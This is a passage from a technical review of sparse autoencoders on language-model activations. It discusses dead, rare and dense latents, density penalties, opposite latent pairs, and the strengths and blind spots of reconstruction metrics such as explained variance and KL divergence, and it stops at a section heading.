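Researchers at Anthropic reported a cluster of latents that fire very rarely in 2023, when they trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. In one of their main autoencoders, 4% of the latents were dead and 7% belonged to the cluster. A replication on a similar model found no dead latents, but about 60% had densities below $10^{-4}$, and a clear gap separated them from the rest. The replication used a simpler method of resetting rare latents during training, which may explain the difference.

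These latents seemed uninterpretable and contributed little to reconstruction. Their encoder rows pointed in nearly the same direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average, so they tended to fire together. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. Their decoder directions had no such pattern. A density histogram cannot show any of this because it treats each latent separately. Ten thousand latents with a density of $10^{-4}$ add 1 to L0 whether they fire on different tokens or all on the same few.

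The shared direction is still poorly understood. A second training run with a different random seed found nearly the same one (the cosine similarity between the two averages was 0.96), which suggests it reflects something in the language model and not just an accident of training. Forcing the autoencoder's weights to be perpendicular to it did not help, because a new cluster formed around another direction.

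Late in the replication's training, the densities in the cluster drifted upwards. This is evidence against the proposed explanation that very rare latents are on their way to dying, because their densities should then fall steadily. The cluster also doesn't appear in every autoencoder. One trained on a two-layer model, and on a different part of the network, had dead latents but few very rare ones.

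A latent with low density can still be useful. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained TopK autoencoders on GraphCast, which represents the atmosphere as activations at 40,962 points on the globe. Points without a tropical cyclone outnumber points with one by about 10,000 to 1, so a latent that fired at exactly the cyclone points would have a density of about $10^{-4}$, which is at the replication's boundary. MacMillan and Ouellette found a latent that tracks cyclones reasonably well, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.48, against 0.01 for the best single neuron. Strengthening or weakening this latent made GraphCast's predicted storms stronger or weaker.

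In the same data, a raw input count can greatly overstate the number of independent examples. A year of six-hourly snapshots contains about 60 million activations, but the cyclone points in one snapshot lie close together, and the next snapshot mostly contains the same storms.

### Why latents die

In a ReLU autoencoder, a latent is trained directly only by inputs on which it fires. When its value before the ReLU is negative, a small change to its encoder row doesn't affect the loss, so the row's gradient is zero. The gradient for its decoder direction is also zero, because it is proportional to the latent's activation. Once the latent doesn't fire on any input, training can revive it only indirectly, for instance by changing the shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$.

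An L1 penalty shrinks activations, which pushes latents towards never firing. Under TopK, only the $k$ selected latents receive a gradient from each input, so a latent that always ranks just below the cut-off receives none.

This suggests that more latents should die when $k$ is small relative to the width, because each has fewer chances to be selected. Bouchacourt and Brison's results fit this fairly well. On embeddings from Google's Gemini model, 29.4% of the 9,216 latents were dead at $k = 64$, 14.1% at $k = 128$ and 4.1% at $k = 256$. On embeddings from a smaller model, BGE, with 3,072 latents, the shares were 5.5%, 1.2% and 1.0%. But Chaudhry and colleagues found no such trend in their TopK autoencoders for Pythia 70M, where the dead share was 2.3% at $k = 16$, 13.9% at $k = 32$ and 12.0% at $k = 128$.

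Chaudhry and colleagues trace the problem, which they call feature starvation, to overlap between dictionary directions. For a fixed dictionary $D$, the ideal code under an L1 penalty is the one that minimises

$$\tfrac12 \lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder has to approximate this code with one linear map and a ReLU. That is difficult if a small change in $x$ can change the ideal code a great deal, and their estimate of this sensitivity grows with

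$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(D_A^\top D_A)}$$

where $D_A$ contains the directions of the active latents and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. For two unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of $c \geq 0$, this eigenvalue is $1 - c$, so raising $c$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the quantity ten times larger. On their account, the encoder cannot follow such abrupt changes, and training silences the latents involved.

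To test this, they generated synthetic data from 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active on each input. When the directions were independent, few latents died. When the directions shared a component that gave pairs an expected similarity of about 0.9, 97.7% of the latents in a TopK autoencoder with $k = 16$ died. Rare directions cannot explain these deaths, since every known direction was active on 1.6% of inputs.

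Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, adds a penalty $\lambda_2 \lVert z \rVert_2^2$ to the loss, which raises the smallest eigenvalue by $2\lambda_2$ and so keeps it away from zero. It also gives each latent its own L1 weight, based on its recent activity. On the synthetic data, this reduced the dead share to 40.9%. The results on language models were more mixed:

- On Pythia 70M, the dead share fell from 13.9% to 1.3% at an L0 of about 32, but rose from 2.3% to 6.6% at about 16.
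- On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 32, it fell from 88.0% to 55.4%, but explained variance fell from 0.505 to 0.199.

The TopK autoencoders in these comparisons were trained without the auxiliary loss normally used to prevent dead latents, so the figures overstate the advantage over TopK as used in practice. It is also unclear which part of the method helps. The paper's formula gives the most active latents the smallest L1 weights, but its discussion attributes the more even use of the dictionary to penalising those latents more strongly. The synthetic test is decent evidence that overlap can cause dead latents, but it doesn't show that overlap is the main cause in language models.

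### Bringing them back

The early remedy was to reset dead latents to new weights during training. The auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use instead gives dead latents a task of their own, which is to reconstruct whatever the main code missed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \big\lVert (x - \hat{x}) - W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{dead}} \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_{\text{dead}}$ is a code that uses only latents currently classed as dead. These latents receive a gradient even though they are absent from the main code, and they move towards directions that would reduce the remaining error. If they move far enough, they start to appear in the main code.

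Bouchacourt and Brison added this loss to their autoencoders for the Gemini embeddings. The share of dead latents fell from 29.44% ± 1.69 to 0.41% ± 1.26 at $k = 64$, and from 14.06% ± 1.61 to 2.00% ± 1.66 at $k = 128$. These are 95% intervals over three random seeds. The interval around 0.41% extends below zero, which is impossible for a share, so the exact share still dead is uncertain. Even the upper end of that interval, 1.7%, is far below 29%.

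The revived latents did not improve search results. At $k = 64$, the autoencoder gained about 2,700 living latents, an increase of 41%, but ranking quality on the medical corpus used for training stayed about the same. On five other datasets, with two values of $k$ each, ranking quality was lower in three of the ten comparisons and about the same in the other seven. The largest drop was from 39.57 to 33.12 on a 100-point scale. Bouchacourt and Brison also train their autoencoder to match queries to relevant passages, so the result may not carry over to ordinary autoencoders. Still, a low share of dead latents is not enough to show that a dictionary is better.

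A latent can be alive but fire too rarely to study. In the BGE autoencoder with $k = 64$, about 5% of the 3,072 latents were dead, but only 2,379, or 77%, had enough examples for Bouchacourt and Brison to generate and test an explanation. They required at least five passages and five queries on which the latent fired, plus a separate text on which it was one of the 20 strongest latents.

### The active fraction over living latents

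Dead latents dilute the active fraction, as they did for the widened copying code. If a share $\delta$ of the dictionary is dead, the fraction over living latents is

$$\frac{L_0}{m(1 - \delta)}$$

which is also their average density. The correction is minor when $\delta$ is 10% but very large when almost everything is dead.

Wu and Zhu (2026) give an extreme example in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*. Two AI models exchanged messages as lists of 512-dimensional vectors instead of text, and a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents and $k = 16$ was trained on these vectors. Only 50 latents ever fired, even though the training included an auxiliary loss and replaced dead latents early on. Averaged over the whole dictionary, a latent fired on 0.39% of vectors. Averaged over only the latents that fired, the rate was 32%, well above the usual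 threshold for a dense latent.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Width $m$ | Dead | L0 / $m$ | L0 / living latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Zhu | 16 | 4,096 | 98.8% | 0.39% | 32% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, TopK on Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 131,072 | 88.0% | 0.024% | 0.20% |
| Bouchacourt and Brison, Gemini | 64 | 9,216 | 29.4% | 0.69% | 0.98% |
| Bouchacourt and Brison, Gemini with auxiliary loss | 64 | 9,216 | 0.4% | 0.69% | 0.70% |
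| Chaudhry and colleagues, TopK on Pythia 70M | 128 | 4,096 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 3.6% |

Wu and Zhu do not treat the 50 latents as the system's natural vocabulary, because the number could also reflect low-dimensional messages, repeated content across positions, or a failure of training. Low-dimensional messages are at least part of the explanation. Every reconstruction is a weighted sum of the same 50 directions and differs from the original by only about 1% of the message's length, so the messages lie almost entirely within 50 of the 512 available dimensions. The dictionary also has fewer living latents than the activation has dimensions, so it lacks the surplus of directions that sparse autoencoders are meant to provide.

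This correction does not help when the surplus latents fire very rarely instead of never. Chaudhry and colleagues report a measure that avoids the sharp cut-off between dead and living, the entropy of the firing distribution:

$$H = -\sum_j q_j \log q_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The exponential of $H$ is the number of latents that would give the same entropy if they all fired equally often. For the TopK autoencoder on Pythia 70M with an L0 of 128, this number is about 530, although about 3,600 of the 4,096 latents are alive. Dividing L0 by 530 gives 24%, compared with 3.6% when dividing by the number of live latents. For the adaptive elastic net, the exponential of $H$ is about 1,770, and dividing L0 by it gives 7%.

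## Whether dense latents are errors or real signals

A latent that fires on 10% to 50% of tokens is hard to reconcile with the hope that each latent represents one nameable concept. It could be a training fault that lowers the reconstruction error on many tokens without matching anything in particular. Or the language model may really carry some information on most tokens, such as the position within the current sentence, and a correct dictionary would then need a latent that fires just as often. Each explanation may well be true of some dense latents. A penalty on frequent latents would improve the dictionary where they are faults but damage it where they are real signals.

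### A penalty on frequent latents

JumpReLU's usual penalty is proportional to L0, the sum of the densities, so one latent with a density of 0.5 adds as much to the penalty as 50 latents with a density of 0.01. Training therefore doesn't select against a latent for being dense if it helps reconstruction. The same is true of TopK.

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the density, so that the penalty becomes proportional to

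$$\sum_j \left( p_j + \frac{p_j^2}{p_0} \right)$$

For latents with densities well below $p_0$, this is almost the ordinary L0 penalty. Well above $p_0$, the squared term dominates. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the latent with a density of 0.5 now receives a penalty of 3.0, while the 50 latents with a density of 0.01 receive 0.55 in total. A penalty on the square alone would also pull rare latents up towards the average density, because at a fixed L0 it minimises the variance of the densities.

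In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the dense latents largely disappeared and the rest of the density histogram hardly changed. At equal L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK.

To test whether the latents had become easier to interpret, the researchers had a language model explain each latent from examples, then use the explanation to predict how strongly the latent fires on new text. The unweighted average of the prediction scores across latents showed no clear pattern. When they weighted each latent by its density, the new penalty tended to score better than the standard one, though Gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, scored best at low L0. Denser latents had lower scores at every level of sparsity, which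 somewhat supports the view that dense latents are errors.

The weighted average is closer to what a user sees on a typical token. If each of the 23,040 additional latents in the widened copying code fired on one particular two-word phrase, these latents would be perfectly interpretable and would make up 94% of a plain average, but only 0.03% of a weighted one. The latents that do the copying would make up nearly all of the rest of the weighted average.

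Smith and colleagues are unsure whether their penalty is an improvement. They had not tested the resulting latents on practical tasks, and they suspect that the penalty may just break a dense latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. The formula favors such splitting, since dividing a density of 0.5 among 50 latents cuts the penalty by more than 80%. A reader raised a further concern in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the relevant part of the update. If dense latents are the axes of a multi-dimensional quantity that the model uses on most tokens, the reader argued, splitting them moves the dictionary away from the model's features even while interpretability scores rise. A member of the team replied that this was quite plausible.

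### Taking the dense subspace away

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson looked at the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of several layers instead of reconstructing its input. They found plausible interpretations for six, including one that fires on content words and others that fire on newlines, on commas, or where a sentence or clause could end. The transcoder had 30 million latents, more than enough to split a dense latent into several that fire less often, so Chen and Batson suspect that the latents that stayed dense all have some interpretable role. But ten latents is a small sample, and they judged the interpretations by eye.

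*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, contains a more direct test. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then removed the part of every activation that lay in this subspace and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. If training itself produces dense latents, new ones should have appeared in the remaining directions, but almost none did. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the new autoencoder still learned many dense ones. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not get rid of dense latents either, as their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

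The control matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of variance. Dense latents probably account for more of the variance, so removing them changes the activations more, and a control matched on variance would have been stronger. The experiment is still good evidence that these latents depend on something in the activations, but it cannot show that the language model uses it. It also cannot rule out that many sparse features share the subspace, since removing the subspace would remove those features too.

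Repeat training runs also suggest that dense latents reflect real signals. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that the subspace spanned by the dense latents stays much the same across random seeds, although the individual latents do not.

### Opposite pairs

Like the copying code, a trained autoencoder can represent a quantity that takes both signs with two latents that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. Let $u_i$ be the encoder row of latent $i$ and $v_i$ its decoder direction:

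$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \; \cos(u_i, u_j) \cdot \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

If another latent has an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.98 with latent $i$, the score is 0.93. Two near-identical latents would also score highly, because the product of two positive cosines is positive, but Sun and colleagues found that scores near 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to −1.

The score rises strongly with density. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The trend also holds for a TopK autoencoder on GPT-2 small and a JumpReLU autoencoder on an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B.

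Pairing does not show whether the latents are errors, since every live latent in the copying code scores 1 even though that code disentangles nothing. A high score does mean that the two latents should be studied together, because the tokens on which one fires show only half of what the line represents.

Opposite pairs also seem to occur only in autoencoders. Anthropic found none among the dense latents of its transcoder. The two most complementary latents had a cosine similarity of only −0.14, with one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and the other for places where it could. A transcoder's latents represent steps in a computation, so there is no particular reason to expect them to form opposite pairs.

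### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues then studied what dense latents represent, using public JumpReLU autoencoders with 16,384 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the latents into six classes, with an automatic test for each.

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with the distance from the start of the text, sentence or paragraph | a paragraph tracker at layer 5 ignored line breaks inserted only for formatting |
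| Context-binding | more than 75% of steering changes go the right way | 81.5% for a pair at layer 13 |
| Nullspace | more than 0.2 of the encoder row's length lies in the 10 directions that least affect the scores of output tokens | removing one pair at layer 25 lowers the entropy of the model's predictions |
| Alphabet | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter | 98 of 100 begin with R, for a latent with a density of 0.16 |
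| Meaningful-word | part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers |
| Principal-component | cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | an opposite pair that changes in L0 and width did not remove |

The nullspace class has the most detailed mechanism. Some directions account for much of the activation's length but have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. The model rescales the activation by its length before computing predictions, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks all the other components and makes the predictions less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed such a component, entropy fell. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed, which is consistent with the model using the component to regulate its confidence.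 Other latents in the class had negligible effects on entropy, so this explanation does not cover them all.

At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents are in the nullspace class, but three quarters of those are dense, and they make up 40% of the layer's dense latents. The alphabet class makes up another 20%, though only 21 of its 114 latents at that layer are dense. Most of the rest are narrower, such as a latent for tokens beginning with "Br" that has a density of 0.006. This is feature splitting, which leaves a broad latent for the letter alongside narrow ones for longer prefixes.

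Few dense latents belong to the principal-component class. One opposite pair covers most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents have little of their length there, or even in the top five components together. Gao and colleagues had suspected that dense codes are built on the directions of greatest variance, but that explanation does not fit most dense latents.

Some of the tests are easy to pass. A rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, and Sun and colleagues describe their cut-offs as reasonable choices for illustration. They applied the position and part-of-speech tests only to dense latents, so we do not know how many other latents would pass.

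### A meaning that changes with the text

Context-binding latents are the hardest to fit into the usual picture of a latent. They occur mostly in middle layers and fire on long stretches of text about one topic, but the topic differs from text to text. For example, a pair of opposite latents at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

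To test whether such a pair affects what the model writes, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases in it on which each latent fired. They first let the model continue the text without intervention. Then they removed the activation's component along the pair's line, added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text, and generated another continuation. A second language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or whether it was unclear.

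The measure is the share of changed judgements that went in the intended direction, which would be about half if the choice of latent made no difference. For several pairs in middle layers, it was above 75%. When the judge received phrases from other texts instead, the share of matches it rated unclear rose from 2–5% to 53–80% across the 11 best pairs.

The rise in unclear judgements is weaker evidence than it looks, because any continuation of a text about casinos will resemble phrases from that text more than phrases from another one, whatever direction one adds. The share of correct changes doesn't have this problem, since both latents' phrases come from the same text. That share suggests that the model uses these lines to mark which of a text's topics is current. Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that each line has one fixed but very abstract meaning. If the meaning does depend on the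 text, no single label is right for such a latent, and an automatic explanation will score badly even though the latent tracks something the model uses.

### What the classes leave out

The six classes together account for less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which would fit the training-fault explanation, but they have no method for telling a mixture from a true dense feature.

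Dense latents that carry a real signal may still not match the model's own directions. Suppose that two perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both present on almost every token, with varying strengths. The correct dictionary uses two latents per token (drawn from two opposite pairs if the strengths can be negative). A dictionary that contains $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 - w_2$ also uses two per token and reconstructs the activation equally well. If the features were sparse, training would favor the correct dictionary, because the other one would need two latents instead of one for a token with only $w_1$ present. Dense features rarely appear alone, so training does little to favor the model's own directions. This would explain why the subspace is stable across seeds when the latents are not. It may also explain why latents that track sentences are hard to tell apart from those that track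 paragraphs.

Most of the classification is based on one language model and one family of autoencoders, with a single width and sparsity setting per layer. The retraining experiment and the opposite pairs have somewhat broader support.

### Latents that carry most of the activity

Density ignores how strongly a latent fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, rank latents instead by dominance, the latent's share of all activity on an input:

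$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}$$

A latent's mean dominance is its share of the total activity on an input, averaged over inputs. A latent that supplies 1% of the activity on every token has the same mean dominance, 0.01, as one that supplies half of it on 2% of tokens. In practice, mean dominance overlaps with firing frequency. The ten most frequent latents supply about 8% of the activity on an input in a typical autoencoder, and more than 30% in some.

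Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 autoencoders. In each, they divided the latents into quarters by mean dominance and sampled 20 from each quarter. A language model wrote an explanation of at most 15 words for each latent, based on the texts on which it fired most strongly. The model then used only the explanation to rank three new texts by how strongly the latent fired on them. The latent fired strongly on one text, moderately on another, and weakly or not at all on the third. The score is the share of rankings that were exactly right, and random guessing would average one in six.

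The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, and the other three quarters scored 64.1%. The difference is statistically significant ($p \approx 7 \times 10^{-8}$) but small (Cohen's $d = -0.278$), and about a third of the autoencoders did not show it. It persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents with similar firing rates, so density alone does not explain it.

The gap varied widely between architectures. It was about 6 points for BatchTopK and 5 for TopK, but Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders had no significant gap. Zhang and Wang attribute the lack of a gap to high L0. Their Gated autoencoders had a median L0 of 127% of the model dimension and their JumpReLU ones 53%, compared with 5% to 7% for BatchTopK and TopK. With so many latents active, none contributes much, and ranking them by dominance means little. In synthetic data where they controlled sparsity directly, all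 15 JumpReLU autoencoders showed the gap, which supports this explanation.

A score of 61.8% is far above chance, so the result doesn't justify dismissing dominant latents as noise. Dominance measures only the size of the code entries, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. A nullspace latent could have a large entry and almost no direct effect on the prediction.

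Zhang and Wang describe a failure they call feature sharding, in which several latents have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In one TopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. One fired on 316 tokens and the other on 57, but they fired together on only 7. Adding either direction to the activation raised the score of the same output token by a similar amount. A density penalty could cause the same failure by splitting a dense latent into several low-density latents like these.

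### Examining a single dense latent

These experiments suggest a sequence of checks for deciding what to do with a dense latent, ordered from least to most work.

1. Look for an opposite partner. Compute the antipodality score and confirm that the two latents do not fire together. If there is a partner, treat the pair as one signed quantity, $z_i - z_j$, from here on. A partner licenses the claim that the dictionary spends two latents on one line, but not that the line means anything. The lack of one is not evidence of a fault, since dense alphabet latents have a wide range of antipodality scores.

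2. Compare the activation's projection onto the latent's direction with position in the text, sentence and paragraph, and the latent's firing with part of speech. Run the same comparison on ordinary latents to see how often it succeeds by chance. A clear correlation licenses a provisional label, which becomes more credible if it survives an attempt to break it, such as inserting extra line breaks. If nothing correlates, generate explanations from one text at a time. Explanations that are specific within each text but vague across texts suggest a context-binding latent, although explanations of any latent tend to fit the examples too closely.

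3. Remove the line from the activation and measure how the model's predictions change. Sun and colleagues compared the effect with that of 50 randomly chosen latents. A stricter comparison would use directions whose removal changes the activation by the same amount, because removing any large component is likely to disturb the model. An effect well beyond the control licenses the claim that the model uses information along this line, though the model's own axes may lie elsewhere in the dense subspace. A null result applies only to the outputs measured.

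4. Retrain without the dense subspace, and again without a control subspace. This is a verdict on the dense latents as a group. If they return only in the control run, their density comes from the activations, and a penalty would probably split or distort a real signal. If they return in both runs, the training method is producing them, which is the best available reason to penalise them. Sun and colleagues used a billion tokens for their training runs. Comparing the dense subspaces of two ordinary runs with different seeds needs no altered activations, but it will not expose a fault that both runs share.

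After applying a density penalty, researchers should search the new dictionary for latents whose decoder directions are close to that of the original dense latent. If several of these latents each fire on a different share of the original's tokens, the penalty has lowered the densities without removing the latent.

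## How well the activations are rebuilt

In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the penalty on dense latents made reconstruction slightly worse. How much that matters depends on the score used. Some common scores compare the activation $x$ directly with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Others replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the language model, run the remaining layers, and compare the new predictions with the original ones.

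These scores measure only fit. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged while dictionaries trained from different random seeds are hardly more alike than random ones.

In the table below, $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the error, $\mu$ is the mean activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. $\text{CE}(\cdot)$ is the model's cross-entropy loss when the vector in brackets replaces the activation. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the actual next token. $P$ and $Q$ are the model's next-token distributions with $x$ and with $\hat{x}$, respectively.

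| Measure | Formula | Perfect score | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | $\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2$ | 0 | depends on the scale of the activations |
| Relative error | $\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert e \rVert / \lVert x \rVert\big]$ | 0 | looks good whenever the mean activation is large |
| Normalised error | $\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 / \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2$ | 0 | a few tokens or directions can dominate it |
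| Explained variance | $1 -$ normalised error | 1 | the same, and a second formula shares its name |
| Cosine similarity | $\mathbb{E}\big[x \cdot \hat{x} / (\lVert x \rVert \lVert \hat{x} \rVert)\big]$ | 1 | does not depend on the length of $\hat{x}$ |
| Shrinkage ratio $\gamma$ | $\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2 / \mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x]$ | 1 | can be 1 when most of $x$ is missing |
| Excess loss | $\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)$ | 0 | misses changes among the wrong tokens |
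| Loss recovered | $1 - \dfrac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)}$ | 100% | depends on how much damage ablation does |
| KL divergence | $\mathbb{E}\sum_v P(v) \ln \dfrac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$ | 0 | counts improved predictions as damage |

### Distances between vectors

Doubling every activation and rescaling the autoencoder to match quadruples the mean squared error, even though the reconstruction is proportionally just as accurate. Papers also scale the error differently. Some average the squared errors over the $d$ coordinates instead of summing them, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) multiplies the result by 100. So raw values are comparable only between autoencoders trained on the same activations, prepared in the same way.

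Dividing the error by the size of the activation removes the units, but size can mean either the length of the vector or its distance from the mean. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses the length, while Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the mean. These choices can give very different results. Suppose the mean accounts for 90% of the activations' average squared length. An autoencoder that outputs the mean for every token captures none of the variation between tokens. Its relative error is only about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) and its cosine similarity is about 0.95, but its normalised error is 1 and its explained variance is 0.

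A reconstruction with the right direction but half the right length also has a cosine similarity of 1. To catch errors of length, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues define a shrinkage ratio $\gamma$ in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The squared error is smallest when all reconstructions are multiplied by $1/\gamma$. For the single latent in the first section, a true strength of 2 and an L1 coefficient of 0.4 give an entry of 1.8, so $\gamma$ is 0.9. In their experiments, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had ratios below 1, which fell further as the penalty grew, while Gated autoencoders stayed close to 1. Multiplying the reconstructions by $1/\gamma$ does not fully repair an L1 autoencoder, because the penalty can also distort the directions it learns.

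A ratio of 1 is only weak evidence of good overall reconstruction. For example, an autoencoder that reproduces the first coordinate exactly and sets all the others to zero has $\gamma = 1$.

It is tempting to skip $\gamma$ and just compare the lengths of $\hat{x}$ and $x$, but an imperfect reconstruction without any shrinkage is still shorter than its input. When $\gamma = 1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2$$

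In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, are about 10% shorter than the activations. An autoencoder with no shrinkage would also produce reconstructions 10% shorter if its squared error were 19% of the activations' squared length, since $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

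### Two scores called explained variance

Let $\bar{e}$ be the average error vector. Two different formulas go by the name of explained variance:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{full}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{EV}_{\text{var}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e - \bar{e} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

The first formula uses the full squared error and is also called $R^2$. The second uses only the variance of the error, so a constant offset in the reconstruction does not lower the score. Suppose a single coordinate has variance 1 and its reconstruction is always 0.5 too high. The squared error is 0.25 on every token, so the first formula gives 0.75. The second gives 1 because the error never varies.

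The two scores always differ by $\lVert \bar{e} \rVert^2 / \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2$. This gap should be small on text like the training text, because the learned bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ can absorb a constant offset. It can grow when someone applies the autoencoder to a different kind of text or to a fine-tuned version of the language model, which is when a warning would be most useful. The Python library scikit-learn offers both formulas, and its `explained_variance_score` is the lenient one.

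The formulas above sum the errors and variances over all coordinates before dividing. When Engels and colleagues predict one vector from another, they instead compute $R^2$ for each coordinate and average the results. These methods can give different values. If there are two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1, a reconstruction that reproduces the first exactly and replaces the second with its mean has an $R^2$ of 0.99 by summing and 0.5 by averaging.

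### Large tokens and large directions

Pooled scores give the most weight to tokens whose activations are far from the mean, and the first token of a text is often one of these. Suppose its activation is ten times as long as the others in a text of 128 tokens. Its squared length is 100 times as large, so it accounts for about 44% of the total variance. If the autoencoder rebuilds this token perfectly and explains 70% of the variance on the other 127, the pooled explained variance is 0.83.

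Leaving out the first token fixes most of this. Engels et al. dropped the first 200 tokens of each text because earlier tokens are generally easier to rebuild. Gao et al. and Chaudhry et al. rescale every activation to the same length, which gives each token roughly the same weight.

A single direction can dominate in the same way. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a blog post from February 2026, compares TopK autoencoders with $k = 8$ on the middle layers of three Pythia models:

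| Model | Explained variance | Cosine similarity | Relative error | Loss with reconstruction / clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.810 | 0.856 | 0.506 | 1.63 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.485 | 1.67 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.961 | 0.809 | 0.574 | 1.73 |

The largest model has the worst reconstruction of the three by every column except explained variance, by which its reconstruction is nearly perfect. In a companion run, the squared error per token was almost four times as large in the 410M model as in the 70M model, but the variance was 18 times as large, so the ratio of error to variance was lower in the larger model.

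Most of that variance lies along one line. The post measures this with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. The ratio is $d$ when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when it all lies in one. At the 410M model's middle layer it was 1.18, so the largest component holds between 85% and 92% of the variance. An autoencoder that captured only this component would have an explained variance of at least 0.85. If the actual autoencoder, which scored 0.961, rebuilt this component perfectly, it would still leave between a quarter and a half of the other variance unexplained. A few tokens with very long activations could create such a component, so large tokens and large directions may be the same problem here.

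The post is weaker evidence that larger models' activations are harder to rebuild. Each autoencoder was trained on only 10 million tokens, with one seed per setting, and the confidence intervals for the loss overlap. When the author trained the $k = 32$ autoencoders on 100 million tokens, the larger model did better, with a loss 8.0% above the clean loss, compared with 10.2% for the 70M model. Explained variance is inflated either way, because the variance in its denominator is large.

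### Why scores from different models do not compare

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) shows how residuals vary across a range of text and image models, using autoencoders with 8,192 latents. At $k = 32$, the residual was 0.19 for the text model BGE-base and 0.39 for the image model DINOv2-base. Within a single model, SigLIP 2 base, it was 0.21 for text and 0.34 for images. Some data may be harder to write as a sum of 32 directions, so these differences don't show that one autoencoder was better trained than another.

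The ranking of models can also change with $k$. The image model ViT-MAE-large had a higher residual than the text model F2LLM-4B at $k = 32$ (0.34 against 0.30), but a lower one at $k = 128$ (0.23 against 0.27). A claim that one model's activations are easier to rebuild than another's therefore needs a value of $k$.

Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare mean squared errors across widths, even for a single layer of a single model, because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck. Choosing 32 active latents from 24,576 instead of 3,072 can convey about 96 more bits per token, not counting the latents' strengths. The error should therefore fall somewhat as width grows, whether or not the additional latents correspond to anything in the model.

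### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

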